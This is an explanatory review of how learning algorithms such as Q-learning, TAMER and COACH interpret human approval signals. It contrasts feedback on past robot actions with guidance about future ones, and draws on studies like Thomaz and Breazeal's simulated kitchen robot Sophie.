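# Human feedback to robots: reward for past actions or guidance for future ones

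## What does it mean to read feedback backward or forward in time?

People can train a robot without programming it or demonstrating the task by watching it act and sending signals of approval or disapproval, such as a button press, a position on a slider, or the word "good" or "bad". Researchers call this evaluative feedback. Most learning algorithms treat each signal as a judgement of what the robot has already done, which is the retrospective reading. A person may also say "good" to encourage what the robot should do next, and an algorithm that allows for this uses a future-directed reading.

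A kitchen robot that should be baking a cake has just made the mistake of moving the flour from the counter back to the shelf. The teacher now wants it to take the empty bowl in front of it, and presses a button that sends +1. On the retrospective reading, the +1 rewards the robot for putting the flour away, so it is more likely to do so again the next time it finds flour on the counter. On the future-directed reading, the +1 applies to taking the bowl, and the mistake earns nothing. If the robot happens to take the bowl next, the press will seem to have worked under either reading, and the teacher may not notice the difference until the flour is out again.

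### The basic terms, worked through on the flour

Most of the vocabulary used here comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical scores. A state is the situation at one moment, such as flour on the shelf, an empty bowl and a hot oven. An action is something the robot can do in that state, such as taking the bowl. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of the robot choosing each action in each state. A reward function scores every step, and the robot tries to maximise the sum of those scores over time.

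Suppose that in a very simple kitchen putting the batter in the oven scores 10 and everything else scores 0. How much that distant 10 matters now depends on the discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1. The robot maximises the return, which Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, write as

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. With γ at 0 the robot cares only about the next reward. With γ near 1 it counts late rewards almost as fully as early ones.

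The value of a state is the return the robot can expect from it. In this example, γ is 0.9. With the flour on the counter, four actions remain (take the bowl, add the flour, stir, put the batter in the oven), so the state's value under the best policy is 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29. With the flour on the shelf, five actions remain and the value falls to 6.56. Actions also have values. Putting the flour away earns an immediate reward of 0 and leads to the state with value 6.56 one step later, so the value of this action is 0.9 × 6.56, or 5.90.

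Advantage is the value of an action minus the value of the state in which the robot takes it. Putting the flour away has an advantage of 5.90 − 7.29, or about −1.4 points. This is the optimal advantage, because it compares the action with the best possible behaviour. Ordinary advantage compares the action with what the robot usually does, so if the robot always puts the flour away at this point, doing so has an ordinary advantage of 0.

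The teacher's robot has no such reward function, only signals from a button, and it must do two jobs with them. Credit assignment means deciding which action or actions a signal is about. Reward inference means estimating, from the signals, the reward function that the person has in mind. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) separates the two jobs by describing a piece of feedback as a target, which is some stretch of behaviour, and a value attached to that target. A button press gives the robot the value but not the target. If the robot chooses the wrong action as the target, it will carry the error into reward inference and might conclude, for example, that the person likes flour on shelves.

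### Which action is the signal about?

Surveys of the field use standard names for the two possibilities. Najar and Chetouani (2020) write in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, "Guidance informs about future actions whereas feedback informs about past ones." Poole and Lee make the same distinction. Broekens gives an everyday example in *Robot Learning from Feedback*. Smiling at a robot after it has taken the right turn towards the food is feedback, while suggesting a turn before it has chosen is guidance.

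These definitions are good, but they classify signals by what the person meant, which the robot does not know. In the kitchen example, the robot receives both kinds as +1. Broekens recognises this problem, separates the form of a signal from the intention behind it, and concludes that a designer cannot simply equate human feedback with reward.

A standard learning rule does equate them. The rule, one of several that Najar and Chetouani set out, updates the robot's estimate Q of the value of the last action a, taken in state s:

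Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, α is a learning rate, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. If every estimate starts at 0 and α is 0.5, the teacher's +1 raises the estimate for putting the flour away to 0.5. The estimate for taking the bowl stays at 0 because the formula updates only the action just taken.

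It would help somewhat if the teacher called out "bowl!" instead of pressing the button. Najar and Chetouani distinguish an instruction, which comes before an action and applies to the current state, from a correction, which comes afterwards and applies to the previous state. "Bowl!" could be an instruction to take the bowl now, or a correction meaning that the robot should have taken the bowl when it was busy with the flour. The robot can identify which object matters but still has to work out which moment the teacher is talking about.

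Reaction time makes feedback harder to interpret even when a teacher judges only past actions. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) put the usual delay between an event and the feedback on it at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The small wheeled robot they trained made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so the decision a person had in mind was roughly 6 to 24 decisions back. To correct for this, they attach each signal to an earlier moment. This makes sense if the signal is about the past, but if the teacher is already thinking about the bowl, it moves the signal further from the action the teacher has in mind.

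### Judged by what has happened, or by where it leads?

Now suppose the teacher really is judging the robot for putting the flour away. The teacher could rate the action by what has happened so far and give it a 0, because it has gained nothing and broken nothing. Or the teacher could rate it by where it leads and give it about −1.4, because the cake is now further off. Researchers who study comparisons between clips of robot behaviour call the first standard partial return and the second regret. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that regret better describes how people judge.

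A judgement about where an action will lead is different from a signal about a future action, though the two are easy to confuse. Broekens comes close to doing so. Some designers treat the human signal as an estimate of value instead of immediate reward, and Broekens remarks that this already uses feedback as an anticipatory signal, since value adds up expected future reward. That is right in the sense that the estimate concerns the future, but the robot still credits it to an action it has already taken. In the kitchen, the robot would conclude that putting the flour away is likely to lead to good results, which is no improvement on concluding that it was a good thing to have done, because the robot would still give no credit to the separate choice of the bowl.

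The teacher's standard affects how the robot should use the scores. If a score leaves out what is likely to follow an action, the robot has to plan ahead to work that out. If the score already includes it, the robot can pick the highest-scoring action without planning. Knox and colleagues show that when the scores are exact optimal advantages, any further planning wastes computation.

People may also judge an action against the learner's habits. MacGlashan and colleagues had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green tiles. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and the dog behaved accordingly for two runs. On the third run, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50. They gave the first step of the third run an average of 9.8 if they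 had been watching a bad dog, −18.3 if they had been watching an alright dog and −10.8 if they had been watching a good one.

The dog took the same step each time, so neither the step's immediate outcome nor a fixed idea of the right route can explain why the feedback changed sign. Advantage, measured against the dog's usual behaviour, explains this better but not perfectly. An alright dog repeating its usual route has an advantage of about 0, yet the people watching it were clearly displeased.

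Which action a signal is about is a separate question. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) analyses one learning method under three interpretations of the human signal: reward, information about the right policy, and advantage. For advantage feedback, it describes the robot acting first and the trainer then scoring that action, so even a forward-looking score is about a past action.

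### An incentive to collect, or a message about what is right?

A two-year-old uses the toilet for the first time and his parents give him candy. He might conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get candy, or that it must be the correct thing to do, since his parents rewarded him for it. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) gives this example and turns each conclusion into a formal model of a learner.

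Their reward-maximising learner treats the teacher's signals as a quantity to maximise. It values an action by the signal it gets now plus the discounted signals it can expect later, as in the return above with the teacher's presses in place of R. Their action-signalling learner instead uses the signals as evidence of which policy the teacher is trying to teach. It calculates how probable each candidate policy makes the feedback so far and chooses its actions accordingly.

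The two learners often behave alike. They are indistinguishable when there is only one choice to make, such as whether to press a lever. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* that the same holds with a discount factor of 0, because the reward-maximiser then ignores future signals too. The two behave differently when the learner looks ahead and can return to where it started. A reward-maximising robot that gets +1 for taking the bowl and nothing for putting it down may keep repeating both actions. A cycle of actions like this, with a net gain in reward, is called a positive loop.

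Robotics researchers have had a similar disagreement. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) contrasts methods that add evaluative feedback to the reward function with methods that treat it as information about the policy the teacher wants.

The robot can treat the +1 as a message and still make the flour mistake. Suppose it thinks the teacher is equally likely to want the flour put away or left out, and expects a +1 nine times in ten after a right action and one time in ten after a wrong one. It puts the flour away, receives a +1 and takes it as feedback on that action. Reasoning correctly from these assumptions, it becomes 90% confident that the teacher wanted the flour put away, when the teacher actually wanted it left out.

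| What the +1 is about | Read as a message | Read as an incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Putting the flour away | Flour belongs on the shelf | Shelving flour earns points, so get it out and shelve it again |
| Taking the bowl | Taking the bowl is right here | Taking the bowl earns points, so put it down and take it again |

Only the lower-left entry is what the teacher meant. If a designer programs the robot to treat signals as messages, the robot moves from the right column to the left but stays in the same row. The upper row can be divided again by whether the person judges by what has happened or by where it leads. A person can reward a good outcome or good prospects, and can send a message about either.

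Evidence about one of these questions therefore settles less about the others than it may seem to. In the first experiment by Ho and colleagues in 2015, 39 people trained virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house and keep out of the garden. Seventeen mostly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the message account predicts. Another 17 rewarded the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house, which fits neither account. Only one participant gave feedback that would suit a dog trying to collect as much of it as possible. This is strong evidence against the incentive reading. But each of the 24 dogs took only one step, and the trial ended once the participant had rated it. There was no next action, so the experiment could not have shown whether people would try to steer one.

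### Early trainable agents

The first systems that let ordinary users send reward had no such restriction. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2001), in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, released a software agent called Cobot into LambdaMOO, an online chat community. Over five months, 254 users sent it 3,171 reward and punishment events. Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues (2002), in *Robotic clicker training*, used a method from professional animal trainers to teach Sony's robot dog AIBO. In the same year, Blumberg and colleagues applied clicker training to an animated dog. All three projects gave people some access to the reward signal, and all three borrowed a model, from reinforcement learning or animal training, in which reward follows the behaviour it is meant to strengthen.

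In 2006, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal questioned whether people would use reward only to judge past actions. They had untrained users give rewards to an agent learning to bake a cake in a simulated kitchen. They called some of this feedback anticipatory reward, meaning that it was directed at future actions.

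## What do people do when a reward button is all they have?

Thomaz and Breazeal built their kitchen as a computer game and named its simulated robot Sophie. With Guy Hoffman, a colleague at the MIT Media Lab, they recruited 18 people from the campus by email and asked them to teach Sophie to bake a cake. They paid each person at least $5, and more for a better-trained robot. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) reports the main results. Thomaz's doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), also reprints the instructions that participants read. The participants had no training for the job, but they rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, with a wide spread.

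Sophie starts in front of a shelf that holds flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray, and can turn to face a table or an oven. It can pick things up, put them down and use one thing on another. To bake the cake, it must mix the flour and eggs in the bowl, pour the batter into the tray and put the tray in the oven, which takes 28 actions in Thomaz's example. A serious mistake, such as putting the eggs in the oven, brings an automatic reward of −1 and sends everything back to the shelf. Sophie learns by the standard rule above, which credits each reward to the last action.

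Participants sent rewards with a mouse. Dragging up made a green box, dragging down made a red one, and releasing the button sent Sophie a number between −1 and +1. They could do this at any time without interrupting the robot. They could also start the drag on a particular object, and the game's log then recorded the reward as being about that object. Sophie's algorithm did not use this information. The researchers had added the option only to learn what people were trying to communicate.

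The written instructions described every message as feedback. Participants read that they could not tell Sophie what to do, that "you're only allowed to give Sophie feedback by using the mouse", and that clicking on an object would tell Sophie "this is what I'm talking about". They then trained the robot for as long as they liked, typically about half an hour, and all but one taught it the task. A software error interrupted four people on the first day, so some analyses cover only 13 participants.

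### Rewards for an empty bowl

The learning rule requires each object reward to be about the last object Sophie used. For 8 of the 18 participants, fewer than half of the object rewards were. This shows a mismatch between how people gave rewards and how the algorithm used them, but not what people meant by them. Some of these rewards may have been late feedback on an earlier object. Others may have been about the latest action but counted as mismatches because of how the log recorded it. For example, if Sophie adds flour to the bowl and the log lists the flour as the last object, a participant who clicks the bowl to judge that action is counted as rewarding a different object.

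The researchers therefore looked for a case where a reward had only one sensible meaning. They counted rewards that people gave to the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf and Sophie was facing it. Fifteen of the 18 participants gave at least one. Sophie had not yet done anything useful with the object, so a positive reward makes much more sense as a request to pick it up than as praise. Thomaz and colleagues conclude that these rewards could only be guidance, and they count them as anticipatory rewards.

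Participants' comments afterwards support this. Many said they had used object rewards to point out the next object Sophie should use, or one it should leave alone. Some added that this "didn't seem to work". It couldn't have, because the learning rule credited these rewards to whatever Sophie had just done. Others said they had never understood what an object reward meant to the robot. According to Thomaz, these interviews were casual conversations without set questions, so nobody led the participants to talk about guidance. However, there is no count of how many people gave each answer.

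### How far the clicks support the conclusion

Calling these rewards "only guidance" is slightly too strong. Thomaz argues that an empty bowl or tray on the shelf is not part of any desired sequence of actions, except in the starting position, but her own example of a correct run contradicts this for the tray. Sophie moves the bowl to the table, then returns to the shelf four times, for the flour, the eggs, the spoon and finally the tray, which is sitting there empty each time. A participant who clicks the tray on the fourth visit may mean "now take the tray", or may mean "good, you came back for the tray", which is feedback on a past action. The same problem arises with the bowl if Sophie carries the flour over first. The published count combines bowls with trays, and first visits with later ones.

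Practice clicks are another possible source of error. The instructions invited people to try out the mouse before they pressed Start, when the bowl and tray were both empty on the shelf. Any practice clicks that reached the log would look exactly like guidance. But neither problem seems large enough to account for 15 of the 18 people, particularly when many of them described the same intention in their own words, so guidance remains the best explanation of most of these clicks.

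It is less clear whether the result would hold for an ordinary reward button, because Sophie's teachers could also point at objects by clicking on them. People normally point to direct someone's attention, and the phrase "this is what I'm talking about" encourages it. Without that option, the same people might have guided less, or they might have guided just as much without anyone being able to tell. When a participant sent a general +1 as Sophie turned towards the bowl, the log would be the same whether the person was praising the turn or urging Sophie to pick up the bowl.

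For this reason, the experiment gives no estimate of the share of all signals that were guidance. The 15 is the number of people who rewarded an empty bowl or tray at least once, and the 8 comes from object rewards alone, which some participants used far more than others.

Most people tried to direct the robot even though the instructions said they could not, which makes the finding more impressive. But the instructions in this first experiment never said that feedback had to concern the last action, so people who took "feedback" to include hints were not breaking the rules. Thomaz's instructions for a later online version did specify that feedback comes after Sophie acts.

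The 18 participants were people around MIT. Even if they had been drawn at random from the public, 15 out of 18 would be compatible with a true proportion from about 59% to 96%. The robot was also a cartoon that acted in discrete steps on five clearly separate objects. A real arm moves continuously, and people may find it harder to see what it could do next. The experiment is good evidence that many people will send guidance through a reward channel if they can point, but much weaker evidence about how often they do it or with what kinds of robot.

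### More praise than criticism

On average, 69.8% of a participant's rewards were positive. Most participants already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before the robot, Sophie, was behaving correctly. This counts against Thomaz and colleagues' initial suspicion that people gave more positive rewards because Sophie did more things worth praising as it improved.

The researchers suggest two reasons. People may have been encouraging Sophie as they would a person, and several said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Or they may have stopped giving negative rewards because Sophie never visibly reacted to them. Thomaz and Breazeal later tested this second possibility with a robot that undoes its last action when criticised.

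Guidance could also help explain why people send more positive feedback than negative. Someone who wants Sophie to take the bowl can send one positive message about the bowl, which is far less work than sending negative messages about the other four objects. If so, some of the positive messages in the 69.8% were meant as guidance rather than praise. A robot that reads every positive message as approval of its last action would then overestimate how well it is doing, especially at the beginning, when it knows least.

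The preference for positive signals also appears with physical robots. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, asked 14 people to press "p" or "n" as they watched recorded runs of a robot arm moving a soft toy to a goal. Half the runs succeeded or came close, and half clearly failed. The robot had a cute face in one condition and a plainer one in the other. Participants gave more positive than negative signals in both conditions, averaging 2.65 positive signals for each negative one with the cute face and 1.71 with the plainer one. The difference between the faces was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.061).

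The runs were already recorded, so no key press could change what the arm did next. This suggests that people favour positive signals even when they cannot guide the robot, although participants who believed they were teaching it may still have tried to steer it. Eggers and colleagues counted positive and negative presses but did not analyse when in a run people made them, so their pilot cannot show whether participants were trying to steer.

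### Teachers who change their methods

Sophie's teachers gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action over the whole session. The rate rose through the first three quarters of training, until many of them were giving about one reward per action or more. Thomaz and colleagues had expected people to tire of giving rewards, based on experience with Cobot.

In interviews, people said they had realised at some point that their rewards were helping, even though Sophie showed no immediate response. Many had worked out by watching that the robot learned in stages, with large improvements all at once. This is a fair description of the algorithm, which explores more or less at random and shows what it has learned only when it starts again after a failure.

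People who gave more than one reward per action could have been using one to judge the last action and another to hint at the next. But when two rewards arrived in the same cycle, Sophie registered only the later one, so a hint would have replaced the judgment before it. The published figures don't show how often this happened.

Object rewards, by contrast, became less common during training. Many people tried them early but had largely stopped by the end, saying that they "did not seem to be working". They were right, since Sophie treated object rewards like any other reward. The amount of visible guidance therefore depends on when in training a researcher measures it and on whether the robot responds. People who get no response may stop guiding, or may continue to guide with general rewards, in which case the log would not show the guidance. A researcher who studied only experienced teachers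 of an unresponsive robot could easily conclude that people do not guide.

Other researchers have found that teachers adapt even when the robot is not learning. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) is a preliminary review of 20 papers on robot teaching. In several of the experiments it covers, scripted behaviour, gaze and apparent responsiveness were enough to make teachers exaggerate their actions and adjust their timing. Sophie's teachers were harder to fool about object rewards, but in both cases people judged what the robot had learned by what it visibly did.

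*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) cites earlier work by the same team in which people corrected a robot sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when it appeared more competent. The paper concerns corrections rather than rewards, but if people time rewards similarly, the usual delay between an action and its reward will shift during training, and a robot that assumes a fixed delay will start crediting the wrong actions.

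### Feedback before the action is over

Nobody appears to have replicated the guidance finding directly. A replication would give new participants a reward channel, describe it as feedback, and count the signals they aim at actions the robot has not yet taken. Thomaz and Breazeal's next experiment gave people a separate control for guidance, so it did not test what people do with only a reward channel. Later observational work mostly concerns when people react, and researchers have to infer what people are reacting to.

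The closest result comes from a study of a physical robot, *How people talk when teaching a robot* (Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues, 2009), in which people talked freely to a robotic dinosaur as it selected toy buildings to knock down. People spoke before the dinosaur had finished an action, and they varied their vocal input according to how well it had done so far.

This counts against any algorithm that expects people to wait until an action ends before judging it. Whether it also supports guidance is less clear. If someone shouts "no!" when the dinosaur is halfway to the wrong building, they disapprove of the approach so far and also want to prevent the collision, so the retrospective and future-directed readings are both partly right. Clicking on an untouched bowl is a clearer case of guidance, because Sophie has not begun the action that the person wants.

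People also react to robots without meaning to teach them. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, recorded the faces of 17 people, mostly computer science students, as they watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi gained $6 for picking up a passenger and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock or $5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the total. The researchers told the viewers only that their reactions were being recorded for research. Two of the researchers later marked every nod, frown, smile and similar gesture in the videos without seeing what the taxi was doing.

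Reactions tended to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. Some of the early ones may be anticipation, since a viewer can often see that the taxi is heading for a parked car. Others may be slow responses to the previous event. Frowns and nods were more informative. Frowns typically began about a second and a half after something bad, and nods about as long after something good. Smiles were common but had little connection with either, so counting a smile as +1 is risky.

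Cui and colleagues then trained a neural network to tell from a person's face which of the three events had occurred. An automatic search chose how much of the recording before and after the event to include, and the best version used nothing from before it. This is only weak evidence that early reactions add little, because with only 17 people the search could have missed a faint signal.

Even a clear early signal would not be guidance, because someone can wince at a crash they see coming without trying to tell the taxi to turn. Sophie's teachers wanted to change what the robot did, while the taxi's viewers had no reason to think their facial expressions could affect it. The result still gives designers a rough idea of when unprompted reactions will arrive, but it cannot show how often people who are trying to teach will use a signal to guide the next action.

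The reactions carried usable information about past events. The network ranked the three events better than chance on recordings it was not trained on. When the taxi adjusted its driving to the live reactions of ten new viewers, it did better than a random policy in nine of the ten sessions.

Cui and colleagues also tried the network on a physical arm that sorted cans into a recycling bin. They suspected that people watching the arm were reacting to whole movements, such as picking up and placing an object, which lasted longer than the stretch of video the network could take in, so they averaged the reactions over each run. The averages put eight runs in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 would be perfect. But an average over a whole run cannot show which movement a person was reacting to, or whether the arm had made it yet.

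## What do learning algorithms take a human signal to mean?

Sophie's learning rule credited every reward to the last action, wherever the person had clicked. Some researchers have instead spread the credit over several recent actions, and others have stopped treating the signal as reward. The kitchen robot from the opening example can serve as a test case for each rule. The robot has just put the flour away by mistake, and the teacher presses +1 to get it to take the empty bowl next.

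### Q-learning with human reward

Sophie learns by Q-learning, which at each step moves the estimated value of the last action part of the way towards a target. The target is the person's signal plus the discounted value of the best action available next. The algorithm treats the signal as immediate reward, and the robot tries to collect as much reward as possible over time.

Suppose the learning rate α is 0.3, the discount factor γ is 0.75 and every estimate starts at 0. The +1 raises the estimate for putting the flour away to 0.3 and leaves the estimate for taking the bowl at 0.

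The mistake then spreads backward. The next time the robot takes the flour off the shelf, putting it away already looks worth 0.3. Taking the flour out therefore earns 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.07, even if the teacher does nothing. This starts a positive loop, because the robot now has a small reason to get the flour out so that it can put it back.

However, the effect of a single reward in Q-learning fades if the teacher never repeats it. If the robot puts the flour away a second time and the teacher stays silent, the algorithm counts the silence as a reward of 0, and the estimate drops from 0.3 to about 0.23. This gradually reduces the effect of a misplaced +1, but it does the same to praise that the teacher did mean for the last action. A teacher who stops giving rewards because the robot is doing well will slowly undo some of their own work.

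### TAMER and the complete verdict

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argue instead that an attentive teacher thinks about where an action will lead before judging it, and judges it soon afterwards. They therefore treat the signal as a full judgement of recent behaviour, so the robot does not need to add up future rewards. They call their method TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement.

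A TAMER robot learns to predict the teacher's signal. At each step it compares any new signal with Ĥ(s, a), its prediction for the action a it took in state s, and moves the prediction part of the way towards the signal. Then it takes the available action with the highest predicted signal. If there is no signal, it leaves its predictions unchanged, because the teacher may be distracted or have stopped training.

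In the kitchen example, with a step size of 0.3, the prediction for putting the flour away rises to 0.3, just as in Q-learning. The prediction for taking the flour out doesn't rise this time, because the robot doesn't look ahead. But the error no longer shrinks when the teacher gives no feedback. Every other prediction is still 0, so one misplaced +1 makes the robot put the flour away whenever the flour is on the counter, until the teacher punishes it for doing so.

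Knox and Stone defend this greedy way of choosing by arguing that a good teacher will keep punishing an unwanted action until another action has a higher prediction, so the robot doesn't need to try actions at random. This is reasonable as long as the teacher and the algorithm agree about which action each signal concerns. A teacher who believes they have just encouraged the robot to take the bowl won't know that anything needs correcting.

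Choosing this way is equivalent to setting the discount factor to 0. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) point out in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* that nearly all earlier systems for learning from human reward already used unusually low discount factors. At a discount factor of 0.75, a reward ten steps away counts for about 6% as much as an immediate one, compared with 90% at the more usual 0.99.

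The method worked well on the tasks that Knox and Stone chose in 2009. Nine people trained a program to play Tetris, and by the third game it was clearing about 66 lines on average. Knox and Stone compared it with published algorithms that learned without a teacher. None of these had cleared more than 5 lines by the third game, though the best went on to clear hundreds of thousands after thousands of games. But Tetris is an easy case for credit assignment, because the program made less than one move a second, which gave a person time to judge each move before the next.

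### Dividing one press among several actions

Knox and Stone also tested a simulated car that had to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. It chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, which is too fast for anyone to judge actions one at a time. For tasks like this, TAMER needs an estimate of how long people take to respond. The designer specifies a probability distribution f over the delay between an action and the signal about it. The credit for each step is the probability that the signal was about that step, which is the area under f across the time the step occupied:

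credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from the step's end to its start, in seconds before the signal.

For example, suppose every delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds is equally likely, so f is 1/0.6 in that range and 0 elsewhere. The robot spent 0.5 seconds putting the flour away, then started reaching for the bowl 0.3 seconds before the teacher pressed the button.

- The reach for the bowl covers the last 0.3 seconds, but only the part from 0.2 to 0.3 seconds ago falls inside the window. Its credit is 0.1/0.6, or 1/6.
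- Putting the flour away lasted from 0.8 to 0.3 seconds ago, all of it inside the window. Its credit is 0.5/0.6, or 5/6.
- Anything the robot has yet to start gets 0.

If each action has a separate prediction and the step size is still 0.3, the prediction for the flour rises by 0.25 and the one for the bowl by 0.05. The bowl's prediction rises only because the robot had already started on the bowl. If the teacher had pressed while the robot was still deciding, which is when guidance would be most useful, the bowl's prediction would not have changed.

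Designers have used quite different windows. For the car, Knox and Stone used a uniform distribution from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. They also illustrate the method with a gamma distribution, which rises quickly and then falls gradually. All their distributions are 0 before 0.2 seconds, on the grounds that people cannot respond faster.

The 0.2-second limit assumes that people are reacting to something the robot has already done. Someone who sees the robot put the flour away and decides to praise it does need a moment to press the button. But someone who wants the robot to take the bowl isn't reacting to the robot taking it, so reaction time sets no minimum delay. The delay can even be negative, with the signal coming before the action.

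Knox and Stone require the credits to add up to 1, which strengthens the assumption. The algorithm can represent uncertainty about which past action the teacher meant, but not the possibility that the teacher meant none of them. Knox and Stone accept that a signal will not always be about a single action, and expect the harm to be small because the credit is spread over recent events. But spreading the credit helps only if the true target is among those events. A later version of TAMER addresses this by having the robot announce its next action, so that the teacher can respond in advance.

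Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced the simple model with a neural network that learns from screen images. They trained it on the Atari game Bowling, and after 15 minutes of feedback it often scored higher than the people who had taught it. Their network learns by reducing a weighted error,

w × [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

where h is the person's signal and the weight w is the same area under the delay curve. They state explicitly that w is 0 when the feedback comes before the action.

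Deep TAMER's window runs from 0.2 to 4 seconds, much longer than the earlier ones. In the kitchen example, it would give the bowl a weight of 0.1/3.8, or about 3%, and the flour 13%. The other 84% would go to whatever the robot did in the three seconds or so before it touched the flour. A longer window is more likely to include the right past action, but it also applies the signal to many wrong ones. Deep TAMER also stores each signal with the actions it might refer to and trains on these pairs again later, so it would learn from the misplaced +1 more than once.

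With a physical robot, the last action in the log may differ from the last action the trainer saw, which matters even if the trainer is only judging past actions. When Knox, Stone and Breazeal trained a wheeled humanoid called Nexi in 2013, they assumed that feedback came 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the behavior it judged. But Nexi took time to change speed, so a new action wasn't visible as soon as it was chosen. During that lag, the trainer could be judging the old movement while the algorithm credited the new one. They made each action last at least 1.5 seconds so that the trainer would have time to see it and respond.

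### COACH and the moving standard

TAMER treats the person's signals as examples of a fixed function, which means the same action in the same state should get about the same rating. In 2009, Knox and Stone suspected this was wrong because people would probably raise their standards as the robot improved, but they had not tested it.

In the virtual dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, described earlier, people's ratings of the same step changed sign depending on how the dog had behaved before. The median ratings are further apart than the averages, at 24 for people who had been watching a bad dog, −23.5 for an alright one and −18 for a good one. The bad-dog group differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. The paper does not give the number of participants, so the size of the effect is hard to judge, but the change of sign is clear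 enough.

The algorithm they built on this result, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats a signal as a measure of advantage, meaning how much better or worse the action was than the robot's usual behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues use a three-action example to explain why such signals change sign. To put numbers on it, suppose a robot can stir batter with a knife, a fork or a spoon, worth 2, 5 and 8 points. If it nearly always uses the knife, trying the fork has an advantage of +3 and deserves praise. Once it nearly always uses the spoon, going back to the fork has an advantage of −3, even though the teacher's opinion of the fork has not changed.

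Many reinforcement learning systems have an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which calculates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. In COACH the teacher is the critic. Each signal f changes the numbers θ that determine the policy π:

θ ← θ + α f × ∇π(s, a)/π(s, a)

Changing θ in the direction of the gradient ∇π(s, a) makes the action more probable. Dividing by π(s, a) stops actions from getting larger total changes simply because they come up more often. If the teacher's signals equal the advantage on average, these updates lead to a policy that no small change would improve.

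Teachers don't need to know the robot's average performance exactly for this to work. They can be too strict or too generous in a given state, as long as they shift their ratings of all the actions there by the same amount. Guidance causes a different kind of error. The teacher sends the +1 only after the robot has put the flour away, because that is when they see the robot needs help, so only that action's rating shifts.

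Suppose that when the flour is on the counter, the robot is equally likely to put it away or take the bowl. The robot has a preference number for each action, both starting at 0, and converts them into probabilities with the softmax formula. With α at 0.3, the teacher's +1 changes the preferences to 0.15 for putting the flour away and −0.15 for taking the bowl. The probability of putting the flour away rises to 57%, and that of taking the bowl falls to 43%. COACH therefore makes the robot less likely to take the bowl the next time the flour is out, because the probabilities have to add up to 1, whereas Q-learning and TAMER left the estimate for taking the bowl unchanged.

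For robots that act quickly, COACH keeps an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions that fades with time:

e ← λe + ∇π(s, a)/π(s, a)

Each signal then updates the policy along the whole trace, which covers only past actions, with older ones counting less. On their wheeled robot, MacGlashan and colleagues skipped the latest 0.2 seconds to allow for reaction time and set λ to 0.95 for signals of +1 and −1. At 33 milliseconds per decision, this halves the credit about every 0.45 seconds. For a special signal of +4 they set λ to 0.9999, so credit takes nearly four minutes to halve and one press can reward a long sequence of behaviour.

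The trainer on this project, one of the researchers, still needed a way to show the robot what to do next, and used a pink ball. After teaching the robot to follow the ball, the trainer led it to a cylinder and then sent +4 to reward the whole trip. Animal trainers call this luring. This method used the ball for guidance and the button for judgement, but it required a trainer who knew that the button could not do both.

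### What the comparisons tested

MacGlashan and colleagues compared Q-learning, TAMER and COACH on a simulated grid, with programs in place of a human teacher. The first program rewarded the learner only for reaching the goal and penalised it for entering forbidden squares. The second also rewarded each correct step. The third gave feedback equal to exactly how much better or worse each step was than the learner's current behaviour. The researchers ran each combination of algorithm and program 99 times.

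| | Goal reward only | Reward for each correct step | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Learned best | Fell into positive loops | Still doing badly after 100 attempts in 14% of runs |
| TAMER | Could fail to learn | Learned best | Never improved in 29% of runs |
| COACH | Poor without a trace, reasonable with one | Learned well | Learned best |

Each algorithm did best with the kind of teacher it was designed for, and COACH handled the other kinds best. The three simulated teachers gave numbers that measured different things, but all of them rated the step the learner had just taken. A fourth simulated teacher, whose rewards indicated which step to take next, would have been easy to write and would have tested the algorithms' shared assumption that feedback is about the step just taken.

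On the wheeled robot, COACH learned all five behaviours the trainer attempted, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three. The trainer was an author of COACH and used methods that suit it, such as giving less praise as the robot improved, so these results alone are weak evidence that COACH is better.

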